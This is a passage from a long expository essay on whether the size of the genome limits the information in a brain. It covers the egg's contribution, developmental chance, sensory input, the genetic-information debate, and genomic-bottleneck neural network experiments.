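To produce a brain, DNA needs a living cell to read it and a suitable place to develop. A brain that can talk or plan also needs years of experience. Accidents during development affect the outcome too. A biologist can therefore accept every figure for the size of the genome and still deny that it limits the brain, because the genome is only one of the things that go into making one. This version of the objection is stronger than Myers's remark that the genome is data and not a program, because each of these sources can be checked separately.

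The limit stated earlier had a single term for all outside input. Split up, it reads:

K(brain) ≤ |genome| + |egg| + |environment| + |chance| + c

Here |egg| is the length of a description of the fertilised egg without its DNA, including the chemistry that makes it work. The next two terms cover whatever reaches the growing brain from outside and the random events that affect it. The constant c depends on the machine. Some inequality of this form must hold, because a computer given all four descriptions could in principle replay the brain's growth. The open questions are how large the last three descriptions are and which of them someone building a machine would have to supply.

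### The egg cell and its chemistry

An egg's DNA comes wrapped around packaging proteins, which leave some stretches open to the cell's machinery and close off others. The egg also holds a particular stock of proteins, and these do the first reading of the genome, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, explain. A rough count suggests how much information this adds:

- Suppose the egg contains some amount of each of 20,000 proteins, and stating each amount takes 10 bits. The whole list takes 25 kilobytes.
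- Cells can attach a small chemical mark to human DNA at about 28 million sites. One bit for each site makes 3.5 megabytes, although the embryo erases most of these marks in its first days.
- The egg's mitochondria, which supply its energy, have their own DNA of 16,569 base pairs, or 4 kilobytes.

The total is under 4 megabytes, compared with 60 to 85 megabytes for the functional part of the genome, but it leaves out where everything is in the egg. A separate list of proteins for each of a thousand regions would take 25 megabytes. The layout of a human egg probably holds far less than that, since fertility clinics can remove one cell from an eight-cell embryo for genetic testing and the other seven can still develop into a normal baby.

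Most of these megabytes may not be additional information. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome, which is nearly the same text, directed both the marks and the proteins in the egg. This account is circular because the genome and the egg each depend on the other, so some information could in principle persist in the cell without appearing in the DNA. One candidate is the genetic code, the table of what the 64 three-letter words in DNA mean. The molecules that apply the table are products of the genome, but they can be made only in a cell that already applies it. Specifying the table takes 64 × 4.4 bits, or about 35 bytes.

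Cloning gives some direct evidence about the egg. In 2000 an American company replaced the nucleus of a cow's egg with one from a gaur, a wild Asian ox. The calf, born in January 2001, was a gaur, so almost everything that makes a gaur different from a cow was in the nucleus. The method fails between distantly related species, so eggs do differ in ways that matter, but an egg from a close relative can work. Kurzweil claimed in 2005, with hardly any evidence, that the machinery for reading the genome does not change the order of magnitude of the estimate, and he was probably right about the egg.

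Recent work on gene regulation has made reading the genome look much more complicated than Kurzweil's short list of enzymes and ribosomes. *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine explainer, reports that the human genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, which are stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins gather to switch on a gene. An enhancer may lie millions of base pairs from its gene, and a protein motor then pulls out a loop of DNA that brings the two together. The regulatory proteins work in groups, and one that activates a gene in one kind of cell may suppress it in another. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, said it was "embarrassing" that nobody knows where all the enhancers are.

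Quanta concludes that the genome is evidently not a program that predictably gives the same outcome in every situation, but ordinary programs also give different outcomes for different inputs. The explainer also points out that the genome itself produces the molecules that regulate it, so their interactions do not lengthen the description. The packaging of DNA stores a record of a cell's past, which the cell copies when it divides, but that record adds information only if something outside the genome and the egg helped shape that past.

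Quanta also cites the biologist Adrian Woolfson, who argues that diet, surroundings, microbes and culture carry information as important as the genome's. All four belong to the environment term.

### Chance

Comparing animals that have the same genome and were raised in the same way shows how much of a brain's wiring the genome leaves open. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms, raised on the same food at the same temperature, at ages from hatching to adulthood. The brain had about 1,300 synapses at hatching and 8,000 in adulthood. Its overall shape hardly changed, and nearly all the places where two cells touched in the adult already existed at hatching.

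The connections at those places differed from worm to worm. Witvliet and colleagues counted two cells as connected if they shared at least one synapse, and sorted the adult's connections into three groups:

| Connections | Share of connections | Share of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Present throughout life at a steady relative strength | 43% | 72% |
| Changing with age in the same way in every worm | 14% | about 12% |
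| Differing between worms, with no consistent trend | 43% | 16% |

The inconsistent connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for the consistent ones. They were least common where motor neurons connect to muscles, which suggests that development is more precise where mistakes would do more harm.

An adult worm's brain has roughly 1,900 connections, so about 800 of them are inconsistent. Naming one pair among the brain's 204 cells takes about 15 bits, so listing all 800 connections takes 1.5 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the worm's genome. Chance therefore affects nearly half of the connections but adds very little to the description of this brain, because the brain is so small.

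Some of the differences between these worms may have arisen because their experiences were not exactly the same. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* controls for experience better by comparing the two sides of one body, which share a genome and have practically the same surroundings. It traces the nerve fibres that control a small muscle in mice, and finds that matching fibres on the left and right of one mouse branch as differently as fibres from two different mice.

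Chance in wiring can also have lasting effects on behaviour. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, studied fruit flies walking back and forth between two black stripes they could not reach. Some flies kept to a narrow, straight path and others wandered. These habits were stable, with correlations of about 0.75 between flies' scores on different days. But when the researchers bred the straightest walkers with each other and the widest wanderers with each other, the two sets of offspring did not differ, and inbred flies varied as much as others.

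The cause was a group of 22 to 68 neurons in the visual system, each of which sends its fibre to one of two areas. These cells inhibit one another during development, and chance determines which area each one connects to. Among 103 flies, those whose wiring differed more between the left and right sides walked a narrower path (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation vanished when the researchers silenced the cells. This chance wiring helps to give a fly a lifelong habit. Recording which area a cell connects to takes one bit, so 136 bits (17 bytes) are enough even with 68 cells on each side.

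No engineer would need those 17 bytes to build a fly, because another set of choices would have produced another working fly. Information theory has a way to separate the two kinds of information. Let S be the set of all the brains that one design could equally well have produced. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(brain) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S|,

where |S| here means the number of brains in the set. The first part, K(S), describes the design. The second picks out one brain from the set, and consists of accidents. For a human brain the second part could be enormous. If chance settled half of Zador's list of connections, it would add almost 2 × 10^15 bits, about 300,000 times the raw genome. As a limit on the description of one particular human brain, the length of the genome is then useless, but K(S) is no larger than before. A program that needs random wiring can call a random-number generator,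 which takes a few lines.

In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) attributes the variation in human brains to both environmental influences and developmental noise. An environment can be far more orderly than noise.

### What the senses contribute

Before a chick hatches, its environment is essential to its development but supplies almost no information. The chick spends three weeks inside a closed shell, while an incubator provides warmth, moisture, fresh air and an occasional turn. Perhaps a hundred bits would specify all the incubator's settings, yet the chick hatches able to see, walk and peck.

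After birth or hatching, the environment could supply far more information. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. At ten waking hours a day, that comes to 1.3 × 10^14 bits a year, or 16 terabytes, roughly 20,000 times the raw genome. This is an upper limit, since much of what the eye sends is repetitive and the brain keeps little of it. Still, it is too high for anyone to dismiss the environment's contribution by calculation, as one can the egg's. Only experiments can show how much of the input a brain needs to develop its basic abilities.

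Classic experiments suggested that experience shapes the brain's wiring. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that changing what young cats see permanently alters the organisation of their visual cortex. Such experiments usually deprived one eye or one sense of input and left the others intact. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) point out a flaw in this method. A deprived region may become abnormal because it lacked activity it needed or because its active neighbours took it over.

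Young zebrafish turn to swim along with a moving background, which keeps them in place in a stream. Barabási and colleagues found that ordinary six-day-old fish turned the correct way 96.7 percent of the time. Fish raised in complete darkness did so 94.9 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time on the first trial in which they saw anything. The researchersкept other fish under a drug that blocks the electrical signals of neurons, silencing the entire brain for the four days in which it forms. Once the drug had washed out, these fish turned correctly 75 to 90 percent of the time and had cells tuned to leftward and rightward motion like those of normal fish. They swam less than half as often as normal fish, partly because of defects in their bodies.

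*Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* supports this result with a different method. Light aimed at neurons that normally receive signals from the eyes triggered the prey-catching tail movement in four of seven zebrafish whose eyes could not send signals to the brain, and in five of seven normal fish. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

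In *Innate or Earned?*, an article on Harvard's website, Barabási argues more broadly that genes specify most circuits and that later changes mainly keep them calibrated. The zebrafish evidence is strong for simple visual reflexes in an animal that must look after itself within days. It is much weaker for people, whose brains, as the article notes, finish developing after birth.

Some visual wiring in mice depends on neural activity, but that activity does not have to come from the outside world. Before a newborn mouse opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retinas. Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, studied retinal cells that respond to motion in particular directions. These cells developed normally in mice that had never seen anything. In mice with a mutation that greatly weakens the waves, the cells still responded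 selectively to vertical motion but not to horizontal motion.

The waves are spontaneous, but *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes them as far from random. They pass through three stages, each driven by different cells or signals. In the second stage, they occur about once a minute. According to AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see*, some of them resemble what an animal would see while moving through the world. In effect, the brain trains on data that the retina generates. Since the genome directs the growth of the retina, the regular features of this data are already part of the genome term. A programmer who copied this method would need to write a wave generator but not record any waves.

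Some abilities depend on experience of the world. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes monkeys raised for a year out of sight of other monkeys, by people who wore masks. They developed the usual patches in the visual cortex for hands, bodies and scenes, but not the patches that respond specifically to faces in normal monkeys. Later exposure to faces did not correct this. The genome provides a way of forming patches for whatever a young monkey often sees, and perhaps a tendency to look at certain things, but it evidently does not contain a description of a face detailed enough to build the face patches.

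Chance determines some details of a brain, and other details would have worked just as well. The information in faces can't be replaced in this way, because a monkey raised on random images would not have learned some other, equally useful set of faces.

### The dispute over genetic information

Some philosophers deny that the genome should come first in any such list. The American psychologist and philosopher Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that the information for building an organism arises during development, from the interaction of genes with everything else, rather than existing beforehand in the genes. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray extended this view, known as developmental systems theory, in the 1990s. As Mitchell and Cheney summarise it, an organism inherits many resources, including the cell, its surroundings and in some species culture, and none of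 them is privileged.

Genes have no special status under the definition of information that Griffiths and Gray drew from engineering. A signal carries information about an outcome if differences in the signal go with differences in the outcome while other conditions stay fixed, and one can choose which conditions to hold fixed. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest decides an embryo's sex. Among eggs with the same genes, the temperature carries one bit of information about sex and the genes carry none. In mammals, the reverse is true.

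The British biologist John Maynard Smith defended the special status of genes in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000). He agreed that the environment also carries information by the engineer's definition, but he thought biologists mean something more by genetic information. A stretch of DNA has its sequence because natural selection kept it for its effects, much as a writer chooses words for their meaning. A change in the weather can also alter an embryo, but it was not selected for that effect. He added that the genetic code is largely arbitrary, like the link between a word and its meaning.

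Griffiths and Gray could answer that selection also shapes other things parents pass on, such as the proteins in an egg or the choice of a nest site. This weakens the claim that only genes carry information in Maynard Smith's sense, but it does not show that the other inherited sources contain much information.

The inequality does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. It adds up the terms without ranking them, as Oyama's followers would want, and it would still hold if the egg contributed more than the genome. Maynard Smith's distinction matters for deciding which bits belong to the design. The 17 bytes that make one fly walk straight are information on the engineer's definition, but selection did not choose them. Mitchell and Cheney make a more practical complaint, calling developmental systems theory "decidedly vague". Saying that many resources interact does not show how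 much each contributes.

### The decoder

Mitchell and Cheney offer a more precise comparison, with a kind of neural network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces a picture, for instance of a horse, to a short list of numbers, and its decoder expands the list into a picture again. Programmers train both on many pictures until the output resembles the input, and the decoder can then turn new lists into pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence is the short list, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. No single number in the list stands for a leg or an ear, just as most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes.

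The comparison shows how the genome argument could have gone wrong. Suppose a network draws faces from lists of 512 numbers, at 16 bits each, using a decoder with 30 million weights. Each list takes up one kilobyte, while the decoder, at two bytes per weight, takes up 60 megabytes. Measuring only the list would underestimate the total by a factor of about 60,000.

Development avoids this problem because an organism builds its own decoders as it grows, which Mitchell and Cheney call a crucial difference from machine learning. The egg's proteins read some genes, the products of those genes create new kinds of cell, and these cells can read parts of the genome that the egg could not. Only the first decoder comes from outside, and it amounts to a few megabytes at most. In Mitchell and Cheney's account, the genome also does not have to specify how proteins fold or membranes stretch, because physics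 and chemistry determine that. It only has to set the conditions under which these processes occur.

A programmer who starts from DNA also has to simulate physics. A simulation that follows every atom typically advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds). A pregnancy lasts about 10^22 such steps, and a newborn has more than 10^26 atoms. Even if each atom needed only one operation per step, a computer performing 10^18 operations a second would take on the order of 10^22 years.

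Practical software therefore needs shortcuts, which can take up a lot of space. AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded shapes of proteins with about 93 million weights, which take up 186 megabytes at two bytes each. That is more than twice the size of the functional part of the human genome, and protein folding is only one step of the process. A programmer could also replace the chemistry of gene regulation with a table showing which of a million enhancers are active in each of 10,000 kinds of cell. The table would have 10^10 entries and, at one bit each, take up 1.25 gigabytes, more than the raw genome. Such weights and tables would probably compress a good deal, but a usable decoder might still be much longer than the DNA it decodes.

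Kurzweil replied to Denton that a designer can study the working brain directly and leave out whatever serves only to assemble it. That reply is reasonable and applies here too, but it changes what the genome's size can prove. The 60 to 85 megabytes measure the instructions for growing a brain out of chemicals. They limit the length of a description of the brain's working principles only if someone can extract those principles without adding much information, and the German neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger has argued that no one can.

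### Whether growth has a shortcut

Hiesinger studies how genes wire the brains of fruit flies, and was one of Linneweber's co-authors. His book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) starts from the same contrast as Kurzweil's argument. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he said that describing a finished brain bit by bit would take a great deal of information, while describing how to grow one would take very little. But his conclusion about building one, "You need to let it grow," was the opposite of Kurzweil's.

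His reason is that each step of growth depends on the one before. Products of the genome change which parts of the genome the cell reads next, so a given step may be possible only once, in one kind of cell. He compares this to Rule 110, a row of squares that are each on or off. A square's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Yet mathematicians have proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. No general method can therefore predict everything it will do, and the surest way to find out is to run it.

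Hiesinger uses the same point against AI researchers who dismiss genetics. He said that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and others consider the genome's one gigabyte so little that learning must do nearly everything. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his reply that a gigabyte can produce "much much more information through a growth process". If information means description length, growth alone does not do this, as the Game of Life shows. But Hiesinger is right that a small genome can produce an elaborate brain before any learning, since a spider can spin a web without being taught. As with Ehrlich's gene shortage, the size of the genome does not show that learning supplies whatever the genes don't specify.

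The argument that unpredictable growth rules out shortcuts is weaker. Rule 110 shows that one can't always work out the end of a process from its beginning, but an engineer who can examine the end doesn't need to. Nobody could guess what pattern the five squares of the R-pentomino will leave, but anyone who has watched it run once can copy down the 116 live squares. Neuroscientists can likewise examine grown brains, though a brain is vastly larger to copy.

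One of Hiesinger's own examples also counts against him. He told Brain Inspired that researchers can build a computer model that detects motion once they know how certain neurons connect and with what delays and signal strengths. The principle is short. The circuit compares the signal from one point in the field of view with a slightly delayed signal from the point next to it, and if they match, something has moved from the second point to the first. The programmer doesn't need to know how the neurons found one another.

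Hiesinger answers that a brain consists of a great many such solutions, most of which involve more than wiring. For example, chemicals that spread through whole regions change how neurons respond, and networks that only adjust the strengths of their connections leave this out. He doubted that anyone was close to training a randomly connected network to do everything a half-gram monarch butterfly does. But he conceded to TechTalks that researchers would need to show that grown networks can do something deep learning cannot, and that "such a demonstration does not yet exist." Since then, developers have trained language models from random weights, with no period of growth, to do a very wide range of intellectual work.

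This does not contradict Hiesinger's claim, which was that growth is the only known route to specifically human intelligence, with the same kinds of information in the network that people have. Kurzweil wanted software with comparable abilities, which may not need to contain the same information. The motion detector is an encouraging case for such software, but it is a small circuit that researchers have studied for decades. Nobody has yet extracted the working principles of the human cortex, so it is unknown whether they are shorter than the instructions for growing it.

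## How a small genome can encode inborn abilities, 2019 to 2026

Hiesinger argued that a brain has to grow step by step. Other researchers have tried the simpler approach of using a program to expand a short code into a whole neural network at once, then testing what the network can do before it learns anything. Much of this work responds to Zador's 2019 argument in *A critique of pure learning*, where he named the genomic bottleneck.

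### Zador's argument from newborn animals

In 2019 the best image-recognition networks learned from large sets of labelled examples. Zador mentioned one system that needed more than ten million questions paired with answers. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to collect that many in a year. Leading AI researchers inferred that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience, using some powerful method that nobody had yet discovered.

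Zador doubted that this could be the main explanation, because many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. In experiments where a mother of one species raised pups of another, the pups still dug like their biological parents. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring already present at birth.

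Natural selection should favour wiring that provides abilities at birth. Zador imagined two species with equal abilities as adults. One has 98 percent of those abilities at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species' young survive that month, and its members can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults more capable. A fruit-eating animal, for example, might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local ones are.

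The genome is far too small to list all this inborn wiring, so Zador reasoned that it must contain compressed rules for wiring. He accepted Kurzweil's premise that the brain's inborn design is no longer than the genome. But he rejected the conclusion that a newborn brain must be nearly blank, which others, starting with Ehrlich and his gene shortage, have drawn from the same premise. Animal brains, he wrote, are not "equipped with a general-purpose learning algorithm ready to learn anything". A short code can produce only some of the possible wiring patterns, but some of those are very elaborate, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to find codes that produce useful ones.

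Kurzweil's conclusion is compatible with this, since he claimed only that the inborn design is short. If Zador is right, a good part of those tens of megabytes probably describes particular skills and expectations about the world, and a general learning algorithm is only one item among many.

Zador also thought the bottleneck might be useful. A network with too many adjustable weights can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones, which researchers call overfitting. A small genome has no room for the details of individual examples, so it can encode only general rules. As evidence that evolution could have produced a larger human genome, he pointed out that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours. This is weak evidence, since a long genome, like the axolotl's, need not hold more design.

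The argument is weakest for people. Zador called humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. But he argued that the human brain seems to use no basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so the gap between a mouse and a person may be smaller than the gap between a machine and a mouse. In 2019 he also noted that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he predicted that only a machine built much like a brain would match human abilities. Language models have since overtaken a four-year-old in language and reasoning without starting from brain-like wiring. Their success counts against his advice to engineers, but it has no bearing on how animals come to have inborn behaviors, such as digging in deer mice.

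### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues based an experiment on the argument, using two kinds of artificial network. A large p-network (p for phenotype, an organism's actual traits) performs a task and represents the brain. A much smaller g-network represents the genome, and its only function is to produce the p-network's weights.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of zeros and ones. Each digit represents a marker molecule that a real neuron might or might not carry on its surface. In the first test, the p-network had to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has its own input neuron, whose label gives the pixel's column in five digits and its row in another five. The 800 neurons of the middle layer are numbered in binary. The program feeds the labels of two neurons into the g-network, which returns the weight of the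 connection between them. It repeats this for every pair that can connect to produce the complete p-network.

The p-network has 636,010 adjustable numbers. The code that generates it, with a separate small g-network for each layer, has 1,973, which is 322 times fewer.

Shuvaev and colleagues describe the goal as making the following quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

G is the code, E₀(G) is the error of the p-network it generates, measured before that network has any training of its own, and H(G) is the size of the code. The number λ sets the weight of size relative to error. In practice, they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

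The training alternates between the two networks:

1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on the task. For the digits, each round used 10,000 pictures.
2. Train the g-network to predict the p-network's new weights from the neurons' labels. It is too small to get them all right.
3. Throw away the p-network's weights and replace them with the g-network's predictions.
4. Train the p-network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

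The first step of each cycle moves the weights towards good performance, and the next two move them towards patterns simple enough for the small g-network to express. After many cycles, the weights have to satisfy both conditions. Step 3 had to be gradual for photographs, which needed a deeper p-network. That network could not learn from the poor weights an untrained g-network produced, so the program at first mixed in only a small share of the g-network's predictions.

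This is lossy compression, because the copy only has to do the task well and need not match every weight.

### Why the code can stay short

A list of connections gets longer with every connection added, but the labels needed to tell neurons apart lengthen much more slowly. If each of N neurons has a different label, each label needs log2(N) binary digits, so doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit per label.

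*Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* describes a simple kind of rule that connects neurons according to their binary labels. Five-digit labels are enough for 32 neurons. Suppose every neuron whose label begins with 101 connects to every neuron whose label begins with 110. Four neurons fit each description, so the rule makes 16 connections. With ten-digit labels, there are 1,024 neurons and 128 fit each description, so the same rule makes 16,384 connections.

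The smallest possible g-network grows just as slowly, because its input is a pair of labels. Each of the 10^10 neurons in the human cortex would need a label of 34 binary digits, so the g-network would have 68 inputs. With inner layers the size of those in the digit test, it would have about 2,400 adjustable numbers and could assign a weight to each of the 10^20 possible pairs of cortical neurons.

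However, those weights would almost certainly be useless. At 16 bits each, 2,400 numbers hold 38,400 bits, so the code could produce at most 2^38,400 different brains, while the number of ways to wire a cortex is closer to 2^(10^20). The logarithm gives the length of the shortest code that can distinguish all the neurons. How much longer a code must be to produce a particular set of abilities depends on how regular the necessary wiring is, which has to be determined by experiment.

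### What the generated networks could do

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the p-networks using the weights the code had generated, without further training. Their second test, CIFAR-10, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. An untrained network with random weights gets about 10 percent right on either test.

| Task | Size of full network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
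|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.37 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.37 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to 10 percent. The ability therefore depended on which neurons the strong and weak connections joined, not just on how many of each there were.

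They also tested two Atari video games. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, a network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well on its first attempt as a trained network, even when its weights were compressed about 3,500-fold. Space Invaders gave similar results. However, training only about doubles a random network's score in BeamRider, so there was less learned ability for the code to capture than in the image tests.

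HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that has to learn to move forward. Its network has only 6,092 weights, which the main test compressed 4.9-fold. The generated network ran well from the first attempt. It also ran more normally than ordinary networks, which often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, since these earned as much reward as running. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, the generated network and one that started with a full set of trained weights both did badly at first, but the generated network recovered much faster. This fits Zador's suggestion that a small code keeps general solutions and loses odd ones.

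Tests of transfer between image tasks gave mixed results. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a code for recognising digits did not help a network learn to recognise clothing in pictures of the same size, though they had hoped it would. The network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that digits are too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

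The code for CIFAR-10 did transfer to photographs of house numbers. A network built from it learned the new task as quickly as one that started with all the trained CIFAR-10 weights, although the code held 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster, reaching 50 percent correct after 3.2 passes through the training pictures, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful in most pictures, while the last layers are more specific to the original categories.

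On CIFAR-10, the task their code was made for, the generated networks started with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training. Zador had argued that inborn wiring allows animals to learn very rapidly, but in this experiment it did not speed up learning on that task.

### The distance to a human cortex

The compression ratios make the method look more powerful than it is, because the p-networks were larger than their tasks required. Shuvaev and colleagues note that deleting weights can shrink a typical network by 90 percent with little loss. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with no middle layer and 7,840 weights gets 93 percent of digits right. The code with 1,973 numbers does about equally well, so it is 322 times smaller than the p-network but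 only about four times smaller than this simple network.

In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news release, Alexei Koulakov, one of Zador's co-authors, described how far the method is from a real brain. He put the cortex's capacity at about 280 terabytes and compared the genome to an hour of high-definition video. That implies 400,000-fold compression, which he said technology "cannot yet match". Counting only the 60 to 85 megabytes of the genome that are functional, the compression rises to between three and five million-fold.

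The 280 terabytes include everything that chance and learning put into one cortex, so a code for the brain need not reach either ratio. Nobody knows how large the inborn part would be if listed connection by connection. The experiments also lack a demanding test. Recognising ten kinds of object is much simpler than what a newborn colt can do, and success on small tasks does not show how the length of the code grows with the difficulty of the behaviour.

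The training method also differs from evolution. In step 2, what a p-network has learned during its lifetime directly changes the code for the next generation. Animals cannot pass on learned connections, although the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed in something similar. Shuvaev and colleagues answer that natural selection can reach much the same result more slowly through the Baldwin effect. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, selection favours those born closest to having it, until most of the skill is inborn. The experiment demonstrates that short codes for some abilities exist, but it cannot show how long blind mutation and selection would take to find them.

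### Wiring rules based on genes

Barabási, who later worked on the zebrafish raised without brain activity, and his colleagues designed a code that is closer to biology. They replaced the g-network with a formula for the whole table of weights, W:

W = X O Xᵀ

The table X records how active each gene is in each neuron, and Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The table O records how strongly the product of one gene attracts or repels the product of another. Suppose gene A has an activity of 1 in the first neuron, gene B has an activity of 0.5 in the second, and the value in O for A and B is 0.8. These genes then contribute 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the weight between the two neurons. The program adds up the contributions from all pairs of genes to get the full weight. Training adjusts only X and O, and the program recalculates the weights W from them after every batch of examples.

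The first version hardly compressed the weights, because X needs a separate entry for every gene in every neuron. For the simple digit network with 7,840 weights, matching the ordinary score of 93 percent took nine genes and about 90 percent as many numbers as there are weights.

In the second version, a neuron's position determines which genes are active in it. Each gene is most active at one point in a layer, and its activity fades with distance from that point, much as levels of regulatory proteins can fade from head to tail in an embryo. Two numbers give the position of this peak and a third gives the width of the pattern. With G genes and L layers, the code has G(G + 3L) numbers, however many neurons there are. The logarithm disappears because the neurons no longer need their own labels.

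With a middle layer of 784 neurons, this version got more than 80 percent of the digits right at 4,000-fold compression, using a code of roughly 160 numbers, about as many as ten genes in two layers require. The g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues needed about four times as many numbers for a similar score. However, a non-biological baseline, which makes the weights by mixing a small set of random patterns, did about as well as the gene-based code on this network. Such extreme compression may therefore be possible more because the digits are easy to classify than because of the wiring rules.

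In *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, an earlier version of the work, Barabási and Beynon (2021) reported better transfer between digits and clothing than Shuvaev and colleagues found. Barabási and Beynon kept the first layer from one task and trained only the last layer on the other.

| Transfer | Ordinary network | Gene-based code with positions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing to digits | under 70% | 80–90% |
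| Digits to clothing | under 65% | 75–80% |

Part of this advantage came from the layout alone. A first layer generated from random genes, without training on any task, also did better than the ordinary network's first layer, though worse than one generated from trained genes. The two groups' results are compatible because Shuvaev and colleagues let the whole network change and measured how quickly it learned.

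Another of Barabási's tests is more relevant to Kurzweil, who counts the ability to learn as part of the brain's inborn design. A network is given one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, adjusts its weights twice, and then sorts new examples. Training optimized the wiring rules for performance after those two adjustments, rather than before them. An ordinary network trained for the same purpose got 89.5 percent right. Networks built from a code a tenth the size got 90.5 percent, and those built from a code a thousandth the size got 83.2 percent. The ordinary network began to overfit as training continued, while the compressed ones did not.

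A short code can specify a network that learns quickly if the search for the code selects for learning. Shuvaev and colleagues selected only for initial performance, which may be why their networks started out better but did not learn faster. A genome could also influence learning without specifying much wiring, and some researchers think it mainly stores reward functions.

### Leaving the details to chance

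All these codes produce the same network every time, but chance determines many of the connections in a real brain. Lachi, Huang and colleagues added chance in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, a study from Zador's laboratory. Their version sorts neurons into types and stores an average weight and a spread for each pair of types. The program then draws the weight of each connection at random from that distribution.

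The design follows earlier work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass. As *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) explains, they used an evolutionary search to choose the probability of a connection between each pair of cell types, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. Their search avoids the Lamarckian step because it did not feed learned weights back into the code.

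Lachi and colleagues compared their random wiring with the original g-network on digits and CIFAR-10. The g-network did better at low compression, but the random version did better at high compression. When the code is too short to specify each weight accurately, encoding a range of values seems to work better than encoding a single inaccurate value.

Controlling a body was harder. With 128 types, enough to avoid any compression, the random networks earned about 75 percent of an ordinary trained network's reward on Ant, a simulated four-legged creature, and about 45 percent on HalfCheetah. Performance declined slowly as the number of types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16.

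The researchers also drew 100 networks from a single code and found they differed a good deal in skill. Those that ran well on normal legs also tended to run well on longer ones (a correlation of 0.64). In a simulated four-legged robot, though, skill on rough ground did not predict skill on stairs. If the same happens in animals, one genome could produce some individuals suited to each kind of terrain.

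In the Ant task, the random networks did better on average than a single network with every weight set to its average value. Lachi and colleagues suggest that evolution may exploit this randomness. But their training scored only randomly drawn networks, so it did not optimize the average network.

A brain's wiring can still be too large to fit into a genome after its neurons are sorted into types. Marcus's yes-or-no table covers 100 million pairs of types. Storing an average and a spread for each pair, at one byte per value, would take 200 megabytes, more than the whole functional part of the human genome. Encoding a brain with that many types would therefore require general rules for the types as well as for the neurons.

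### Modules and growth

Novella objected to Kurzweil that each copy of a brain module has its own connections. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested a small case of this problem in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (June 2026). Their network reads a stream of zeros and ones and has to remember the most recent digits. In one task it reports whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, and in the other, whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier.

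The program first trains one module of 20 to 80 neurons to handle two digits. Once the module is right more than 98 percent of the time, the program copies it, and the copy learns to handle three digits. It adds more copies for longer memories. Every copy has the same internal wiring, but the connections from one module to the next differ. In an earlier study, Hamidi's group found that copying those connections as well did not work, which supports Novella's view.

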